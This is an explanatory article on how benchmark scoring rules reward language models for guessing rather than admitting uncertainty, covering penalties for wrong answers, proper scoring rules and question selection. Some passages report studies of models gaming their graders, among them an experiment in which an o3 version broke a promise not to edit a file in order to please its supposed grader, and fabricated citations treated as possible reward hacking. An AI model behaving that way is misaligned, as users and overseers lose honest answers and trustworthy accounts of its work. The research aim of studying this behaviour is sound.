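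The general proof assumes that the grader gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response, and that the number of possible responses is finite. At least one response must then have some chance of earning the point, so abstaining is never the best choice. This holds for any beliefs about the answer, and for models that can search the web, since a search may find nothing. The only exception is when a test counts "I don't know" as correct. The bias test BBQ does this when it says that a Christian and a Muslim ran from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

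Guessing raises accuracy much more on some tests than on others, and the proof doesn't show by how much. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. If each question has four options, blind guessing on the other 400 adds about 100 right answers and raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. If the questions ask for birthdays, guessing adds about one right answer, or 0.1 percentage points, which is well below the test's sampling error of about 1.5 points. Accuracy grading therefore gives almost no reward for inventing a birthday. It could explain the preprint's opening example only if a model developed a habit of guessing on questions where guesses often succeed and then carried it over to questions where they almost never do.

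### o4-mini and its more cautious successor

OpenAI's web page about the preprint compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, almost never abstained, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the questions. The last three columns show the models' scores, in points per 100 questions, if the evaluator deducts $L$ points for each error.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0.1 | Score at L = 0.5 | Score at L = 1 |
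|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 16.5 | −13.5 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 19.4 | 9 | −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model, although it makes nearly three times as many errors. If each error carries a penalty of $L$, the two scores are equal when $24-75L=22-26L$, which gives $L=2/49$, or about 0.04. The published percentages are whole numbers, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06. At any larger penalty, the newer model scores higher. At a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, so either would have done better by not answering any questions.

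Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison for the *Nature* article, where they call the newer model GPT-5-mini. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini now overtakes o4-mini at a penalty of about 0.08 per wrong answer, which is still very small. Other pairs need a larger penalty to change places. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose SimpleQA results appeared earlier, it is about 0.37.

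In the rerun, the researchers told both models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then abstained on just 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the earlier run was therefore due to abstaining rather than to knowing less than the older model. But its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It answered an extra 61.7% of the questions and gained 5.8 percentage points of accuracy, so about 9% of the extra answers were right, assuming its other answers stayed much the same. When it was free to abstain, 43% of its answers had been right. GPT-5-mini had therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, but this still lowered its score under accuracy grading.

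### Ten popular benchmarks

A scoring rule can influence developers only if prominent tests use it. To see how common accuracy grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in June 2025, which together use ten benchmarks. Stanford's HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, combine existing tests. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) each rank models on a test of their own.

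| Benchmark | What it tests | How it scores a response | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Automatic checks | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the known answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Rating out of 10 by a language model | Partial |
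| BBH | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Match with the known answer | None |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing software problems | The fix must pass tests | None |
| HLE | Expert questions in dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with the known answer | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, may also favour guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know", but a "fair" response that contains factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6. Four of the benchmarks, including WildBench, also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept wrong answers.

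The researchers picked leaderboards for their prominence, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. HELM's full collection is much larger and includes tests such as BBQ that do give credit for "I don't know". Prominence is still a reasonable criterion, since the argument concerns the scores that developers care about. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, gave results for GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE. A bigger weakness is that some of the ten have little to do with factual guessing. IFEval has tasks like writing a summary without commas, where "I don't know" would be a strange reply.

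HLE reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but accuracy is its main measure. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination either. A model that answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

They conclude that new hallucination tests won't be enough. If a model opens too many replies with "Certainly", developers can fix this with a single test, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other benchmarks. Abstaining does lower the score on nearly all of them, so adding one test that rewards it still leaves many that penalise it. They propose changing the main benchmarks themselves and stating the penalty for errors in each question, which a later section examines.

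### Why there will always be questions a model can't answer

How a test scores abstentions matters mainly because models cannot learn every answer. Some facts are not recorded anywhere, and pretraining leaves gaps in what a model learns from those that are. Kalai and colleagues analyse these gaps by relating the task of producing valid text to that of judging whether a text is valid.

Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid texts, drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A pretrained model can take this quiz without further training. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible falsehoods. The evaluator counts a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and as "false" otherwise. The theorem is

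$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the quiz ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, $\delta$, compares the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff with the total the training source gives them.

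The proof considers the two mistakes that are possible in the quiz:

- A falsehood passes as valid. The model must have given it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, while each falsehood makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the quiz. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the rate of generated falsehoods as to the quiz error.
- A valid text fails. The model gives all such texts together a probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, although they may be common in the training source. If the model's total probability below the cutoff is nevertheless about right, most of it must lie on falsehoods.

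The second step depends on $\delta$ being small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the training data better. This weak form of calibration concerns the probabilities of whole texts, not the confidence a model states. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is also small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

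The quiz is hard when the training text contains nothing that would help to tell true from false. Kalai and colleagues model such cases as "arbitrary facts", and show that a pretrained model's error rate depends on the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, which they call the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$. With $N$ training examples and a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

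where $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The singletons, which are the birthdays the model saw once, serve only to estimate how many birthdays it never saw, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Using them this way does not imply that the model forgets them. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are of people whose birthdays appear only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next mention will be of somebody new. If the model names a date for that person, it will almost certainly be wrong.

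The correction terms weaken the guarantee more when there are fewer training examples. With $\delta=0$ and a singleton rate of 20%, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million, but gives no guarantee for 10,000.

The bound also rests on strong assumptions. The training text contains no errors, questions come from the same distribution in training and in use, and each answer can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these conditions fail. The most important assumption is that each answer is random and independent of all the others. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows where the proof uses it: the training data contains no clue to an unseen birthday, so the date could as well be chosen after training, and no classifier can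 beat chance on it. Real facts often come with clues. A name, for example, may suggest a person's nationality or decade of birth, and a model that used such clues could make fewer errors than the bound implies.

The singleton rate doesn't explain invented citations well, although they are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors and publishers repeat a publication's details in many places, so the singleton rate for citations should be low. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that models are poor at storing such details. Invented citations don't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum. The singleton rate better explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since capitals appear many times in training data. Kalai and colleagues also cite an experimental study by Miao and Kearns as largely confirming the relationship between the singleton rate and hallucination.

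Hallucination still isn't inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know". This is consistent with the theorem because the system isn't designed to match the distribution of its training text, so its $\delta$ is large. Later training could teach a language model to abstain in the same way, so it matters whether developers have a reason to train it that way.

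### Do accuracy leaderboards cause hallucinations?

On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A leaderboard ranks models after their training, so it can affect them only when developers use its scores to choose training data, methods or the version to release. The proof does not cover these decisions.

The preprint's ties to OpenAI give some reason to want independent evidence. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, reads it as a statement of the company's institutional position as well as a technical contribution. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, as the *Nature* article discloses. Putting much of the blame on public benchmarks is convenient for a developer, although this does not affect the mathematics.

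Training can also reward guessing directly, without a leaderboard. Chris Hay, an engineer quoted in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, observes that reinforcement learning rewards a model for being right and so discourages it from saying "I don't know". If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the expected-score argument applies to training too.

The closest test of this idea is a study of invented references, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models from three families at four stages of training. The rate of fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations,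 without labels showing which were real. It preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time because that output contained more citations, so a grader that doesn't check whether citations are real would reward fabrication.

However, one of the study's main preregistered predictions failed. The rise was not greatest where fabrication was most tempting. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, so a model may produce references simply because someone asked for them. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and he notes that proof would require changing the reward during training.

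An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model had learned about its grader. According to 钛媒体 (2026), in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”*, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies were then given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise not to edit a file. With a late training version of OpenAI's o3, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%, so the model's behaviour followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of the leaders. This makes it more plausible that training can produce models that adapt their behaviour to a scoring rule, but the task did not involve guessing facts.

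Human preferences could produce confident guessing even if no one graded models by accuracy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people who compare responses during post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models learn this preference. Moon's comparison of training stages fits this explanation, since overconfidence rose during preference optimisation while accuracy barely changed. But developers may also use benchmark scores to choose preference data, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

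The evidence on how developers use scores is mixed. When Kalai and colleagues added a simple consistency check to four leading models, both errors and accuracy fell in all of them, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. But OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so the company evidently considers other things too. Because gpt-5-thinking-mini guesses when told to, a developer could also recover the lost points by adding that instruction when it runs a benchmark itself.

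Some hallucinations also seem to have declined while accuracy grading remained common. The UA.News article *Новые ИИ-модели почти перестали выдумывать академические ссылки* summarises a non-peer-reviewed analysis that tested 20 recent models on prompts that had exposed 50 known quirks of earlier ones. The newer models rarely or never cited non-existent academic sources. If that is right, accuracy leaderboards did not prevent the improvement, though they may have slowed it.

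However, invented sources are relatively easy to catch, and subtler errors remain common. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results from HalluHard, a test of longer conversations. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had an error rate of 7% for whether its sources existed and 29.5% for whether they supported its claims. According to the article, developers may also have tuned some open reasoning models to benchmarks, because these models hallucinated a lot despite good scores elsewhere. That pattern fits the incentive explanation, but it could have other causes.

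Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that hallucination is built into the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer must always produce a next token, so in their view it cannot withhold an answer. They think its probabilities reflect only which patterns are common in text, not knowledge or ignorance, so rewards could change only the style of its output. As evidence they offer their "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails the check. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

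Kalai and colleagues agree that pretraining produces errors. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, which a transformer can learn to produce. GPT-5-mini abstained mainly on questions that it would have got wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can't determine when to abstain. It may be relying only on how familiar or difficult a question is, as Ackermann and Emanuilov would expect, but even that is enough to prevent many errors. The Licensing Oracle shows that an external check can work when it has the relevant facts, but not how many errors better incentives would prevent without such a check.

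## Which scoring rules make honest uncertainty the best strategy?

Accuracy grading favours guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". An evaluator can change this by deducting points for wrong answers, or by asking the model how likely it is to be right and scoring the probability it states. Either method can give the highest expected score to a model that acts on its honest beliefs. The two methods are closely related, because a common way of scoring probabilities is equivalent to averaging over many different penalties for wrong answers.

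### How a penalty sets a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\,L=p\,(1+L)-L$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when

$$p>t=\frac{L}{1+L}$$

The value $t$ is the correctness threshold. The table shows $t$ for the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues used in their experiments, and the expected score for answering at three levels of $p$.

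| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

When the penalty $L$ is zero, the rule is ordinary accuracy grading. The evaluator has to choose $L$, ideally to match the harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing an elevator's capacity limit.

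The rule gives a model an incentive to act on its confidence, but it can't make that confidence accurate. Suppose a model assigns its answers an 80% chance of being right when only 60% of them are. At a penalty of 3, it will answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average. A penalised test therefore detects overconfidence only when it leads the model to answer when it should abstain.

Over a whole test, the average score is

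$$\text{coverage}\times\frac{a-t}{1-t}$$

where $a$ is the share of the model's answers that are right. A model beats the always-abstain baseline only if $a$ is above $t$. This is why gpt-5-thinking-mini scored below zero on SimpleQA at a penalty of 1: only 46% of its answers were right, and the threshold was 50%.

Evaluators can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0, then answering has an expected score of $p$, so it is again the better choice when $p>t$. Multiplying every score on the penalty scale by $1-t$ and adding $t$ converts it to this one. With $L=3$, the scores 1, 0 and −3 become 1, 0.75 and 0. At any one threshold, the conversion can't change how models rank. Kalai and colleagues preferred to reward abstention because the instruction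 is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure.

The idea predates language models. Chow derived the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition systems. In his model, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes it, misclassifications and rejections each carry a penalty, and the system should reject a case when classifying it has the higher expected penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and $1-t$ for a rejection, the system should reject whenever $1-p>1-t$, or $p<t$.

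### What exam marking shows

Examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the usual formula, which deducts $1/(k-1)$ points per wrong answer when each question has $k$ options. A candidate with 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-option test scores $25-12/4=22$. Blind guessing succeeds with probability $1/k$, so its expected score is

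$$\frac1k-\frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k-1}=0$$

The corresponding threshold is $t=1/k$, the success rate of a blind guess. A candidate who can rule out even one option should therefore answer. In Frary's example, a candidate can rule out only one option on each of 15 four-option questions. Guessing among the remaining three should give 5 right and 10 wrong, for a gain of 1⅔ points. *To Guess or Not to Guess*, an analysis of exam scoring using decision theory, concludes that answering never gives a lower expected score than omitting.

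The exam formula is a poor model for testing whether a system admits ignorance, because it deducts only enough for errors to make random guesses score zero on average. On a four-option test it deducts a third of a point per error, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. An evaluator who wants answers only above 75% must deduct 3 points, nine times as much. If the question asks for someone's birthday, with 365 possible dates, the exam formula would deduct 1/364 of a point.

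A penalty for wrong answers doesn't change rankings if nobody abstains. With $C$ right answers out of $N$ and a penalty of $L$ per wrong answer, the score is $C-L(N-C)$, which rises with $C$ whatever the penalty. Frary makes this point about exams and adds that studies have generally found the benefits and harms of formula scoring to be minimal.

Penalties are also known to make scores depend on a candidate's attitude to risk. Frary reports that some candidates wrongly believe random guessing will lower their scores, and that others are timid. Both groups tend to score lower than their knowledge deserves when they skip questions on which they could have eliminated an option. Candidates with false beliefs about the subject, by contrast, lose fewer marks if they are timid.

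For people who dislike risk, the choice between penalising errors and rewarding abstention also matters. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that the two are equivalent only for risk-neutral candidates, and reports a field experiment in which differences between the rules fitted this explanation. If $L=1$, a risk-neutral candidate answers when her chance of being right is above 50%. A candidate who values a score of $x$ points at $1-e^{-x}$, a standard way to represent dislike of risk, answers only above 73% if errors lose a point, and only above 62% if abstaining earns half a point instead. The penalty makes answering riskier because the best and worst outcomes are two points apart, compared with one point under the reward.

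Researchers have looked for this effect mainly in differences between men and women, with mixed results. *Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations* analysed 15 exams. Women abstained 3% more than men and got 3% fewer answers right, while the share of wrong answers did not differ significantly. This suggests that the women skipped questions they could have answered correctly, but the researchers chose these exams for their large gender gaps. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* found no significant gender difference on tests that penalised wrong answers and had one right answer per question.

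A test-taker's boldness or timidity affects the score, which is a defect if the examiner wants to measure knowledge. This matters less when testing language models, because a model that abstains too much or too little is worse for its users whatever it knows. To measure knowledge separately, an evaluator can repeat the questions and tell the model always to answer, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

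### Scoring a stated probability

A test at a single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below that threshold. At $t=0.5$, a model that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure will both answer. To tell them apart, the evaluator can ask each model to state its confidence, $q$, and compare it with the outcome, $y$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

An obvious penalty is the distance between them, $|y-q|$, but this encourages exaggeration. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

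$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q=p+q(1-2p)$$

When $p$ is above 0.5, the penalty falls as $q$ rises, so the best report is 100%. When $p$ is below 0.5, the best report is 0%.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, name the Brier score and the logarithmic score as the most popular strictly proper rules. As penalties, where lower is better, they are

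$$\text{Brier}=(y-q)^2,\qquad \text{Log}=-y\ln q-(1-y)\ln(1-q)$$

To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, write out its expected value and complete the square:

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on what the model reports. The first is zero if $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so only an honest report is optimal.

For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope with respect to $q$ is

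$$\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above it, so the minimum is again at $q=p$. The table gives the expected penalty under each rule for a model that is 60% sure.

| Reported confidence | Distance | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% (honest) | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | Infinite |

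The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat confident errors. For a wrong answer at 99% confidence, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty barely changes, while the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9. At 100%, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite logarithmic score, because they gave zero probability to at least one outcome that occurred. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic score treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin".

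Ghosh and colleagues found that language models often state very high confidence, so an evaluator who uses the logarithmic score has to cap the stated values. The result may then depend heavily on whether the cap is 99% or 99.9%.

### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

A stated probability can be turned into a decision at any threshold. Suppose an evaluator applies the rule that pays $t$ for abstaining at every threshold from 0 to 1, and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence $q$ is above $t$. At thresholds below $q$ the model answers and earns $y$. At thresholds above $q$ it abstains and earns $t$. Its average score is

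$$\int_0^q y\,dt+\int_q^1 t\,dt=qy+\frac{1-q^2}{2}$$

Because $y$ is either 0 or 1, $y^2=y$, and the result can be rewritten as

$$\frac{1+y}{2}-\frac{(y-q)^2}{2}$$

The second term is half the Brier penalty. For example, a model that states 80% confidence averages 0.98 points if it is right and 0.18 if it is wrong.

The first term is what the model would score if its confidence were 100% whenever its answer was right and 0% whenever it was wrong. It would then answer at every threshold when right, averaging 1 point, and always abstain when wrong, averaging half a point. The Brier term is therefore the number of points the model loses because its confidence differs from those values.

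The average also shows why honesty is best. At each threshold, the model should answer if and only if $p>t$, and reporting $q=p$ leads to the right decision every time. Suppose a model is 60% sure but claims 90%. This changes its decision only at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, where it answers when it should abstain. Its expected loss at each of these is $t-p$, which ranges from 0 to 0.3. Averaged over all thresholds, the loss is 0.045, or half of $(0.9-0.6)^2$.

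Other proper scores give some thresholds more weight than others. Apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted mixture of threshold scores. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits Shuford and colleagues with first studying this connection in 1966 and Schervish with generalising it in 1989. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the integral for the Brier score.

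The exercise is short. At threshold $t$, a model loses $1-t$ by abstaining when its answer is right, and $t$ by answering when it is wrong. Give each threshold a weight of $1/(t(1-t))$, and the total loss is

$$\int_q^1\frac{dt}{t}=-\ln q\quad\text{if right},\qquad \int_0^q\frac{dt}{1-t}=-\ln(1-q)\quad\text{if wrong}$$

The logarithmic score gives a confidence threshold of 0.99 about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 0.5. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it suits an evaluator who has no particular use in mind. For a medical system that should answer only when nearly certain, the Brier score gives a lot of weight to thresholds that nobody would use. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a family of weightings with two adjustable parameters, in which the Brier score is the symmetric, bounded case.

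Averaging over thresholds also breaks the equivalence between penalties and rewards for abstaining. The conversion from the reward scale to the penalty scale divides by $1-t$, so an average on the penalty scale gives extra weight to high thresholds. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, take this average and obtain

$$q\quad\text{if right},\qquad q+\ln(1-q)\quad\text{if wrong}$$

This score is also proper, and it penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer scores −1.4 at 90% confidence and −3.6 at 99%. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, GPT-4o answered 11.7% correctly and averaged −5.06. It would have scored about the same by claiming 99.9% confidence in every answer, and zero by claiming 0%. The score is useful where one confident error could be disastrous, but a few extreme values may dominate the average.

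Two proper scores can weight the thresholds differently and so rank the same models in a different order, as happened with the solar flare forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss at every threshold, which gives a Murphy curve. If one model's curve is lower everywhere, that model is better under every proper score. If the curves cross, the better model depends on the threshold, which a single average would hide.

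An evaluator may be able to estimate a proper score without stated probabilities. The loss at a threshold depends only on whether the model's confidence is above it. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this fact to estimate proper scores for classifiers from yes-or-no replies alone. To apply the method to a language model, an evaluator would tell it different thresholds and record when it abstains. This would work only if the model based every decision on the same underlying confidence.

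### When the model also chooses the answer

The proofs that the Brier and logarithmic scores are proper take the answer as fixed. A weather forecaster doesn't decide whether it rains, but a language model chooses the answer that it then rates. If the evaluator uses the Brier score alone, a model can answer "Napoleon" to every question about chemistry, state 0% confidence and receive a penalty of zero. This is a perfect score, and it is an honest one, because the model correctly reports that its answer is wrong. (An evaluator who leaves abstentions out of the average creates another loophole, since a model can then abstain on everything but its surest answers.)

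Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied this problem for a training reward. They add 1 point for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty:

$$y-(y-q)^2$$

If the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected score is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

The expected score rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. A bonus of 1 is the smallest that creates this incentive. With a bonus of 0.5, the expected score would be $p^2-p/2$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 0.5, and a deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

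The same bonus doesn't repair the logarithmic score. The expected score for an honest report is then

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p=0.2$ this comes to $0.2-0.32-0.18$, or about −0.30, while a deliberate error at 0% confidence scores 0. The table compares the three rules, all written so that a higher score is better.

| Probability that the answer is right | Brier alone | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus logarithmic |
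|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic version, a model gets a better expected score by deliberately answering wrong whenever its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. On a hard test, this could apply to most of the questions.

Damani and colleagues prove that no finite bonus for right answers completely removes the incentive to give wrong answers deliberately, because the logarithmic penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. A larger bonus can make this incentive very small. With 5 points for a right answer, a deliberate error scores better only when the best answer is less than about 2% likely to be right. The logarithmic score can therefore still be useful, but adding it to accuracy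 on a 0-to-1 scale creates a strong incentive to give wrong answers.

The average over thresholds explains why a bonus of 1 for a correct answer is right for the Brier score. Doubling that average and subtracting 1 gives exactly $y-(y-q)^2$, the reward that Damani and colleagues use. At any single threshold, the best expected score is the larger of $p$ and $t$, so choosing an answer that is more likely to be correct can never lower it. An average of such scores has the same property as long as it keeps the term for correctness, which the Brier score alone omits.

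This also means that an unlimited penalty is not a problem in itself. Wu and colleagues derived a score with no lower limit, but they built it from threshold scores that include the points for a correct answer. The expected score for an honest report is $p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $p$ does, so a model has no reason to choose a worse answer.

### Why expected calibration error is not a proper score

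Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy within bins, can reward a less honest report. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and knows which 50 answers are each 90% likely to be right and which 50 are each 30% likely. It could report those probabilities honestly, or it could report its overall average of 60% every time.

With a very large number of questions, both strategies would have an ECE of zero, so ECE would give no reason to prefer honesty. With only 100, the honest report has the worse expected ECE, at about 0.042 against 0.031. Even when 90% confidence is well calibrated, a sample of 50 answers will usually not be exactly 90% correct, and ECE counts the gap in each bin as an error. When all the answers are in one bin, lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. The Brier score clearly favours the honest report, with an expected penalty of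 0.15 against 0.24.

Smaller bins make the problem worse. If each bin contains one answer, ECE is the average of $|y-q|$, the distance penalty that encourages a model to claim 0% or 100%. AUROC doesn't require honest probabilities either, because it depends only on their order.

ECE can still help to diagnose what is wrong with a model's confidence, provided that the ranking depends on a proper score. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average Brier score into three parts:

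$$\text{Brier}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}$$

The uncertainty term depends only on the share of answers that are right. Models A and B in the earlier example both got 60% right, so the term is 0.24 for each. Model A, which gave every answer the same confidence, has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so its Brier score is 0.24. Model B has a miscalibration of 0.10, but its discrimination is 0.24, so its Brier score is only 0.10.

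## How should questions be chosen and "I don't know" be graded?

A scoring rule needs questions with known answers, and someone has to grade each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. Poor choices of questions or grading method can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident, or penalise a careful model for mistakes it didn't make.

### Questions the model may not be able to answer

SimpleQA contains questions about facts that are on record but that a given model may not have learned, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Wei and colleagues had human trainers write each question so that it had a single answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered it without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. To make the questions hard, they also had each trainer look at replies from four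 OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and write a new question unless at least one reply was wrong.

The best model tested, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly and 48.1% incorrectly. Claude 3 Haiku abstained on 75.3% of the questions but still got nearly four in five of the rest wrong, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model abstains when it should.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found that SimpleQA was partly wrong and repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores as they did so.

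| Version of the question set | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| After removing shared sources and near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| After removing sources whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| After balancing topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| After removing questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
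| After accepting approximate numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| After dropping the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The F-score, which is the headline result for both tests, is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among those the model attempted. With $C$ right answers and $A$ attempts on $N$ questions, it simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2C}{N+A}$$

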